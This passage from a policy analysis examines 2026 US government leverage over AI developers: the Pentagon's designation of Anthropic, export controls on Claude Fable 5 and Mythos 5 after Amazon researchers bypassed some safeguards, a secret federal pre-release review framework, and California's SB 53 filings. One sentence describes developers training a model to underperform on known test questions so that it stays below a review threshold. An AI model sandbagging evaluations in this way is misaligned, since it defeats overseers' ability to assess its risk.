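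Anthropic also continued to share information with the government after the designation. It briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before giving outsiders access in April. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model two months later. Lin cited the cooperation that followed the briefing as evidence against the government, reasoning that officials were unlikely to work so closely with a company they truly suspected of sabotage.

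Safety information mattered more in the D.C. Circuit. Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had described how the company trains Claude to follow a written "constitution," and the majority drew on their accounts. But Anthropic publishes that constitution, so the government did not need a confidential filing to learn about it.

On the available evidence, the government's access to confidential safety information played almost no part in the designation. The refusal at the center of the dispute was public from February 26, and Hegseth could have made and carried out the same threat even if no AI company had ever given the government a confidential safety filing.

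### Contract terms as leverage

The government had leverage as a buyer and because it could extend the dispute to other buyers. The contract alone gave it little leverage. It was worth $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year, roughly 0.5% of the almost $20 billion in annual revenue that Bloomberg reported Anthropic was on track to earn. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures, including the ban on doing business with military contractors, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

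Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic would be safe if it accepted his terms. But in the California case, the government argued that it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected Anthropic. If Anthropic expected this, the threat gave it less reason to agree.

Anthropic refused despite the possible losses, saying that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose. The D.C. Circuit noted evidence that the refusal had brought the company customers. Anthropic also had some leverage, because until shortly before the dispute it had supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and the military was still using Claude in Iran after the designation.

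The pressure may have had more effect on other companies. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the February 27 posts, and in June it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The designation may not have influenced either decision, but Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had turned a law against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool of federal purchasing.

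Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the government can still put "any lawful use" terms in its contracts and decline to buy from companies that object. Lin's ruling explicitly left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. This pressure requires no accusation or evidence of wrongdoing. It is weaker than a designation because a company that refuses loses only the government's business, but it applies to every supplier at once.

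Civilian agencies have taken similar steps. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, removed Anthropic from its main purchasing program after Trump's order. In March 2026 it also proposed a standard clause for AI contracts that would let the government use a vendor's AI system for any lawful purpose. The clause would also require vendors to disclose which AI systems they use on a contract and whether they have modified those systems to comply with rules other than those of the US federal government.

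Those disclosures would give GSA comparable information about many competing vendors. An official could learn, for example, that a company had changed its model to satisfy European regulators, and raise this when the contract came up for renewal. Purchasing terms could then give the government leverage from what it knows about a company, in addition to the ordinary leverage of a large customer.

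## The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three months after the Pentagon's designation, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a license. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off worldwide. Unlike the designation, this order followed a private warning about a weakness in a model's safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had fixed the weakness and promised the government more information.

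### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

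Officials knew the launch was coming. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and met no objection. A person close to the company said the government had approved the deployment, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says on the record that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

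On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, which leaves open whether officials had asked for its view.

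Officials spent hours on the morning of June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1:00 p.m. to say the company had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat," and gave no details. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10:00 p.m. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit seeking government records, describes the 90 minutes as the time allowed to comply with the directive. If the Anthropic source is right, the deadline had already passed when the letter made the informal demand legally binding.

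Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person "wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

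The two sides then talked almost daily. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public on July 1.

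### A private letter to one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls exports through a public list, which applies to all exporters, of the goods, software and technology that need a license. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company that it now needs a license for a particular item or transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period that usually comes before a new rule.

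BIS can do this privately because the regulations let it act on the risk from a specific export, and that risk may concern only one company's products or customers. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but BIS did not need their approval to impose the license requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

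Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation covering exports that might end up with military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis in the public record for fearing this, given the models' reported ability to support cyberattacks. But the law firm knew of no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person in every country because of that fear.

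A more basic doubt is whether letting someone use a model exports anything. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The model's weights.** These are the clearest case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But they stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.
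- **Particular outputs.** Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include some of what a model writes. An essay in Just Security makes a similar argument, with the example of code for a missile guidance system.
- **Access to the running model.** This is the broadest target and the hardest to fit within the law.

BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor its source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

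The government's best reply may be that enough access to a model could transfer some of its abilities abroad through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing one's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that this would persuade a court. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chat with Fable a controlled release. Lutnick's letter also weakens the theory based on outputs, because it named the models themselves and did not identify any prohibited outputs.

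Rozenshtein thought the order, unlike the supply chain designation, had a "facially plausible" legal framework. In his view, whether that framework could justify a ban on all foreign access depended on how well Fable's safeguards worked, the point on which the two sides disagreed.

No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored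 access.

The weak legal basis did little to reduce the pressure on Anthropic. If it had fought a lawsuit as long as the California case over the Pentagon's designation, its best models would have stayed offline all summer. By negotiating with the Commerce Department, it got them back online in less than three weeks.

### What the government learned, and from whom

Before launch, the government had confidential information from Anthropic about the release date and the results of early testing. It could have used either to ask for a delay, which would have been much less disruptive before June 9 than afterward. By Anthropic's account, officials raised no objection. Less than a day after Amazon's call, they shut the models down. Commerce had the same legal powers before launch and at the shutdown, so the new information from outside most likely explains the change.

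Kessler disputed this at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he named CAISI as the body that assesses models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) also attributes the concerns partly to reviewers at the National Security Agency. Officials may well have checked Amazon's report before acting on it, but if the government's own testing had been the main reason they acted, its silence before June 9 would be hard to explain. Anthropic also says that CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong."

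Earlier information from Anthropic may still have influenced how officials read the warning. They already knew a good deal about Mythos from the company's briefings, and perhaps from classified tests reported in the press. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none had passed the bar Mythos set. But anyone could have known roughly this much, because Anthropic had publicly called the earlier version of Mythos too dangerous for general release.

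The information that seems to have mattered most was therefore a confidential report from Amazon, not a filing by Anthropic. A use-limitation or firewall clause that covered only developers' own filings would not have stopped officials from acting on it. Information from a third party can also put a developer in a weaker position than its own filing would, because a company knows what it has filed and can prepare an explanation. On June 12, Anthropic had only verbal evidence from the government and had to work out which report had prompted the order.

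Third parties may have their own motives for giving tips. Amazon stood to lose money if its warning damaged Anthropic, so its tip is less likely to have been malicious. The other callers are unnamed, and any competitor among them could gain customers from a shutdown. An agency that acts on such tips within hours has little time to consider who benefits.

### The security case for the order

The strongest reason for acting fast is Anthropic's own statement that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable runs on the same model, only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. When a company that both sides trusted showed a way past some of those safeguards, officials could reasonably want the model offline while they investigated. Anthropic would lose some revenue if the alarm proved false, but a real weakness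 could lead to attacks on hospitals or banks.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the order as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the government turned to export controls after it asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials also wanted time to strengthen their own defenses. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official expected this to take a few weeks.

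A weakness in Fable's safeguards does not explain why the order also covered Mythos, which only approved partners could use. Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, that was too closely linked to China. If that report is right, export law was a less strange choice than it first appears, at least for Mythos.

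The technical evidence against Fable was weaker than the urgency of the government's response suggested. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the software flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at the company's request, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that defenders of a system would normally ask. Kessler gave Congress only a general description of the government's own evaluation.

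The order restricted every foreign user for 18 days, when a pause of a few days to check a credible warning would have been easy to defend. It also initially barred foreign employees who might have helped to fix the problem. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies. The government had no standard way to require, for example, a quick repair or a temporary limit on certain requests.

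Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth publicly celebrated it, although his department did not issue it. Allies of the administration denied any connection, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The terms on which Commerce lifted the controls are better evidence than either reaction. Officials using the controls to win the Pentagon dispute would probably have required Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, but none of the reported terms did so. The terms concerned security, though they covered much more than the weakness Amazon had found.

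### Information as the price of relief

Once the controls were in force, the government's leverage came from its ability to lift them. Anthropic, last valued at more than $900 billion, had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and each day the models were offline gave customers a reason to try a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials told the company they would remove the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect that concessions would get the controls lifted.

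GMT8 Press' *Anthropic promises to deepen its cooperation with the White House* (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives had sent Lutnick a proposal for closer cooperation by June 18. The June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases." The final letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, extended this commitment to future models. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail the same day.

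| Subject | Commerce letter, June 30 | Anthropic's statement, June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Future models | Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases | Expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards |
| Misuse | Report "any malicious activity" | Report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them |
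| Security weaknesses | Detect and address risks proactively | Investigate quickly and share new safeguards for independent testing |

Anthropic also promised to provide staff to help government testers and computing power for government research, and to work on a voluntary industry standard. It had already trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Relief from the export controls therefore depended on a technical fix as well as on information.

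The differences between the two versions could matter later. A duty to report "any" malicious activity is much wider than a promise to report significant cases. Working with the government on "releases" could mean anything from giving notice to asking permission. Lutnick's wording is closer to permission, since he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

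Anthropic might have provided some of this anyway. It had spent nearly two years working with the government on pre-release testing, and says its commitments reflect that work as well as new proposals. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block unacceptably dangerous models. The company objected to how officials had used their power, and asked for a transparent process set out in law.

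But Anthropic made the offer while its models were offline, and Commerce cited the resulting commitments as a reason for lifting the controls. The company described parts of the cooperation as expanded. The pressure probably increased the government's access, although some of the increase might have come later anyway.

Before June, Anthropic could have ended its voluntary sharing without breaking any license condition. The clearest change is that Commerce has now, according to Baran, reserved the right to restore the controls if the company fails to meet its commitments or if circumstances change. A report of malicious activity could count as such a change, so Anthropic may have to give the government evidence that would justify another order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce."

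At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the nominally voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

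## The secret federal framework for reviewing unreleased models

The voluntary process Kessler mentioned is based on Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which is public, and a secret framework that contains the detailed terms. Together they let officials see models from several competing developers before release.

### How the order works

The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

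1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to trusted partners.
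4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to an analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners before general release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the decision on coverage belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

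The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." A developer can therefore decline to participate without breaking any rule. But the clause applies only to that section and does not change the Commerce Department's export powers. According to the Mondaq analysis, participation would be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refused could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

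Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. The framework may therefore contain a clause limiting how the government uses the information, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose test results appeared in an unrelated dispute would need some other legal basis to sue.

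### The release of GPT-5.6

The agencies had 60 days to write the framework, but OpenAI had a new model ready before they finished. On June 24, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Officials at the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, together with colleagues from the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

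OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Accounts of the government's role in choosing them differ. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI said it supplied names and officials gave feedback. Altman told staff in a memo, quoted by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer." If the memo is accurate, officials could veto individual sales.

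CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 8 that the Commerce Department had approved a wide release. The model became available to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also praised the government's technical abilities. But Fortune (2026) noted that he did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed specific dangers or made broader concessions.

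### Why OpenAI agreed

When officials made their request, Anthropic's two newest models had been offline for almost two weeks under the June export controls. OpenAI described its decision as voluntary. An Axios source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic cut off access. If so, the treatment of Anthropic cannot explain why OpenAI initially showed officials the model.

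OpenAI had other reasons to limit the initial release. Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April, so a staggered launch was not unusual. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still cited uncertainty about what such tests can measure as a reason for a phased release.

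OpenAI disliked the arrangement. It said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It accepted the limits because it thought they were "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks." OpenAI must therefore have expected a longer delay if it refused, and Anthropic's shutdown was the obvious example. Altman had just spoken to Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic.

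A rough calculation shows how strong that fear had to be. Suppose each day of restricted sales cost OpenAI as much as a day of shutdown. Accepting 13 days of limits would then make financial sense only if refusing raised the chance of an 18-day shutdown by at least 72 percentage points. But nobody knew in late June that Anthropic's shutdown would end after 18 days. If OpenAI feared a 60-day shutdown, an increase of 22 points would have been enough. OpenAI may have worried as much about the uncertain length of the controls as about Commerce having imposed them.

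OpenAI probably accepted a condition it objected to largely because of the treatment of Anthropic. Officials could ask before the launch because they and OpenAI were already cooperating, and the request was easier to accept then because no customers yet depended on the model. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI published much the same comparison on June 26, when it wrote that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, but officials had the advantage of knowing this before the launch.

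### What is known of the August framework

On August 4 the White House showed its framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those attending agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish the document. One official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" information to the public merely because it was unclassified.

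Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects press accounts of the framework. According to these accounts, the framework covers closed-source models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "advanced capabilities" or the threat.

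Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use of it. Because of this last condition, a company that relies on its newest model for its own research would lose that help for a month, which might delay its next model.

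If these accounts are right, the framework gives officials more discretion than the order seemed to. The order tied coverage to a benchmark threshold. A developer might estimate its model's score from its own tests, but it cannot predict how officials will apply an undefined standard of risk.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also asks who has the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favors the large companies that have seen the text. In August, senators pressed the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law and requested an unclassified explanation of current policy within 30 days (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

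### One agency, several competitors

By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five competing developers. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements to fit the president's AI plan, according to SenX AI (2026), a news digest citing Bloomberg. The agreements let the government compare results across companies that cannot see one another's results.

In a hypothetical example, developers A, B and C each submit a new model to the same agency, which measures how often each model's safeguards fail to stop a harmful request. The agency has not published a passing score, but it is more likely to restrict a model with a higher failure rate. A restriction would cost the model's developer $1 billion, but the developer can avoid it by accepting the agency's terms.

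| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failures | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Chance of restriction if it refuses | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Most it would concede if all results were public | $50 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| Most it would concede knowing only its own result | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |

The last row assumes that each developer knows the three possible chances but not whether its own result is the best, the middle or the worst, so it uses the average, 25%.

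Suppose the agency wants every developer to accept terms costing $240 million. Only C would agree if the results were public, but all three would agree if they were secret. A would then give up almost five times its real expected loss.

The agency could get more by dealing with the developers one by one. If it proved to C that C had the worst result, C would concede up to $500 million. A and B, having heard nothing, might still concede $250 million each. Without the agency lying, the concessions could total $1 billion, compared with $750 million if the results were public.

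This depends on A and B not knowing how the agency decides what to tell each company. If they knew that it always warned the worst performer, they would take its silence as good news. Each would then estimate its risk at 12.5% and concede at most $125 million, and the total would fall back to $750 million. The agency therefore benefits from keeping its practices secret as well as the results. Executive Order 14409 does not specify those practices, since it lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate."

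Developers also negotiate without knowing everything their rivals have conceded. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the government and the companies as negotiating access case by case. Anthropic published the main commitments it made while its models were offline, but OpenAI has not described its "many changes." A third developer negotiating in August could have used Anthropic's terms as a guide but not OpenAI's. Officials knew both companies' terms and could have cited whichever helped them more.

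There is no public evidence that officials have misled a developer about its rivals or used the comparison to win an unrelated concession. However, they have collected commercial information from developers as well as test results. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government said it drew trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An office holding several such lists would know which customers competing developers wanted to serve first.

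### What companies can learn for themselves

Developers have some information about how the government reviews models. Those at the August 4 meeting reviewed the same framework and can discuss what it means, although antitrust law gives them reason to be careful about coordinating launch dates or other commercial terms. Developers can also hire former officials who know how the agencies make decisions, though these officials may not reveal a rival's results. Some former officials speak publicly, including Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and has since criticized what he calls an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

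Companies also publish many results themselves. OpenAI's preview announcement compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Mythos Preview and reported scores on a cyber benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built with several developers. Once a model is on general release, competitors can test it directly. The government's advantage is therefore greatest in the weeks before release and for results on the classified benchmark, which no company can reproduce.

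Public federal evaluations would reduce this advantage by giving every developer the same comparison. In June, Senator Ted Budd sent a letter (U.S. Senate, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) asking about reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He noted that the reports came soon after the executive order. Reports cited by a senator are weaker evidence than a published directive, and any order to CAISI may have had exceptions. But if the reports are accurate, CAISI continued to test models, as it did with GPT-5.6, while only the government and the companies the government chose to tell could see its findings.

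### The case for a secret benchmark

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. A realistic test of whether a model can break into computer systems may include attack methods or software flaws that nobody has fixed. Publishing it could help attackers and show foreign governments which capabilities worry the NSA most. Developers could also train a model to do badly on known questions so that it scored just below the threshold but remained dangerous. Naming trusted partners would also show spies which companies to attack for early access to a powerful model.

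Jake Taylor, who was responsible for setting up CAISI, nevertheless thinks the government should develop public, standardized testing tools. In an article that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to a federal court, he argued that the benefit of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk of disclosure to adversaries. His argument is persuasive for general testing methods, since outside researchers could find mistakes in them. It is less persuasive for live attack methods, because a single disclosure could cause damage before anyone fixed the flaw.

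Most of the reasons for secrecy apply much more to the test questions than to the framework. The government could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge it, just as an examination board can publish its syllabus and marking rules while keeping its questions secret. The executive order says the benchmarking process should be classified, but it does not say this about the voluntary framework.

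Officials could also tell each developer in confidence where its result ranked. This would not reveal any test questions or competitors' names. In the example above, A would learn that it had the best result and would concede at most $50 million.

### The fight over the records

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four federal agencies on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that it sought the text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the process. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. Later in September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's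 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

The suit first produced 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the fact that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government answered that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Its index describes them only briefly:

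| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law barring disclosure, and privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners the government had cleared, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, a law barring disclosure, and confidential business information |

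The index does show that officials were clearing partners the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and more than a month before they finished the framework. They were still clearing partners in mid-September, so the limits on GPT-5.6 were not a one-time arrangement. The only record the government identified on legal authority was the draft executive order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

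In August, an official implied that the framework was unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the national security claim. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. But officials had already shown the framework to a group of competing companies, which weakens the argument that its basic terms are too dangerous to reveal. The national security claim is stronger for the messages about partners, because they identify organizations with early access to covered models.

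Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by November 6. On November 19, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reported that the head of the office that sent the October refusal was leaving. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was reportedly set to take an acting role at the White House. If Davies runs the office, a Pentagon official will control developers' confidential customer lists while the Pentagon is still fighting one of them in court.

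## Confidential filings under the California and New York laws

Unlike the federal framework, the state rules on frontier AI are public statutes, so anyone can read who receives a developer's filings and what officials may do with them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind the California law is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims.

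### What California developers publish and what they file

Most duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on "large frontier developers," companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold must report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model.

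| Document | Contents | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | Facts about a new model, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | At or before release | The public |
| Incident report | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
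| Summary of internal-use assessments | Catastrophic risks from models the company uses itself | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

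The Office of Emergency Services is part of the governor's office. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can submit both kinds of confidential filing. Members of the public can also report incidents there, so the state could learn of an accident from a victim or a competitor before the developer reports it.

The quarterly summaries may be the most revealing of these documents, because they concern models that outsiders cannot test. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" the company makes and sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty gives companies a reason to assess their models less rigorously, or not at all.

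### The amendments of September 2025

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal models. Lawmakers amended the bill on September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a staff analysis of the amended text, records that they replaced this requirement with one to send the state confidential summaries.

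The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments gave the state information that the public would no longer see, but left it less able to check that information or penalize violations.

The law's stated reason for secrecy is that the filings might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Three business groups (CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) still objected to the amended bill, calling quarterly reporting unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the state. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalize practices that the company and many other developers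 already followed.

The concern about theft is reasonable, since a summary could describe weaknesses in a company's most powerful unreleased model, but it justifies redacting technical details more than withholding every summary. SB 53 already lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

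### Who may use the California filings

Both kinds of filing are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so the state can refuse a journalist's request for them. The exemption does not by itself forbid officials from releasing a filing, though other laws protect trade secrets.

The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They may share reports from whistleblowers at AI companies on the same terms.

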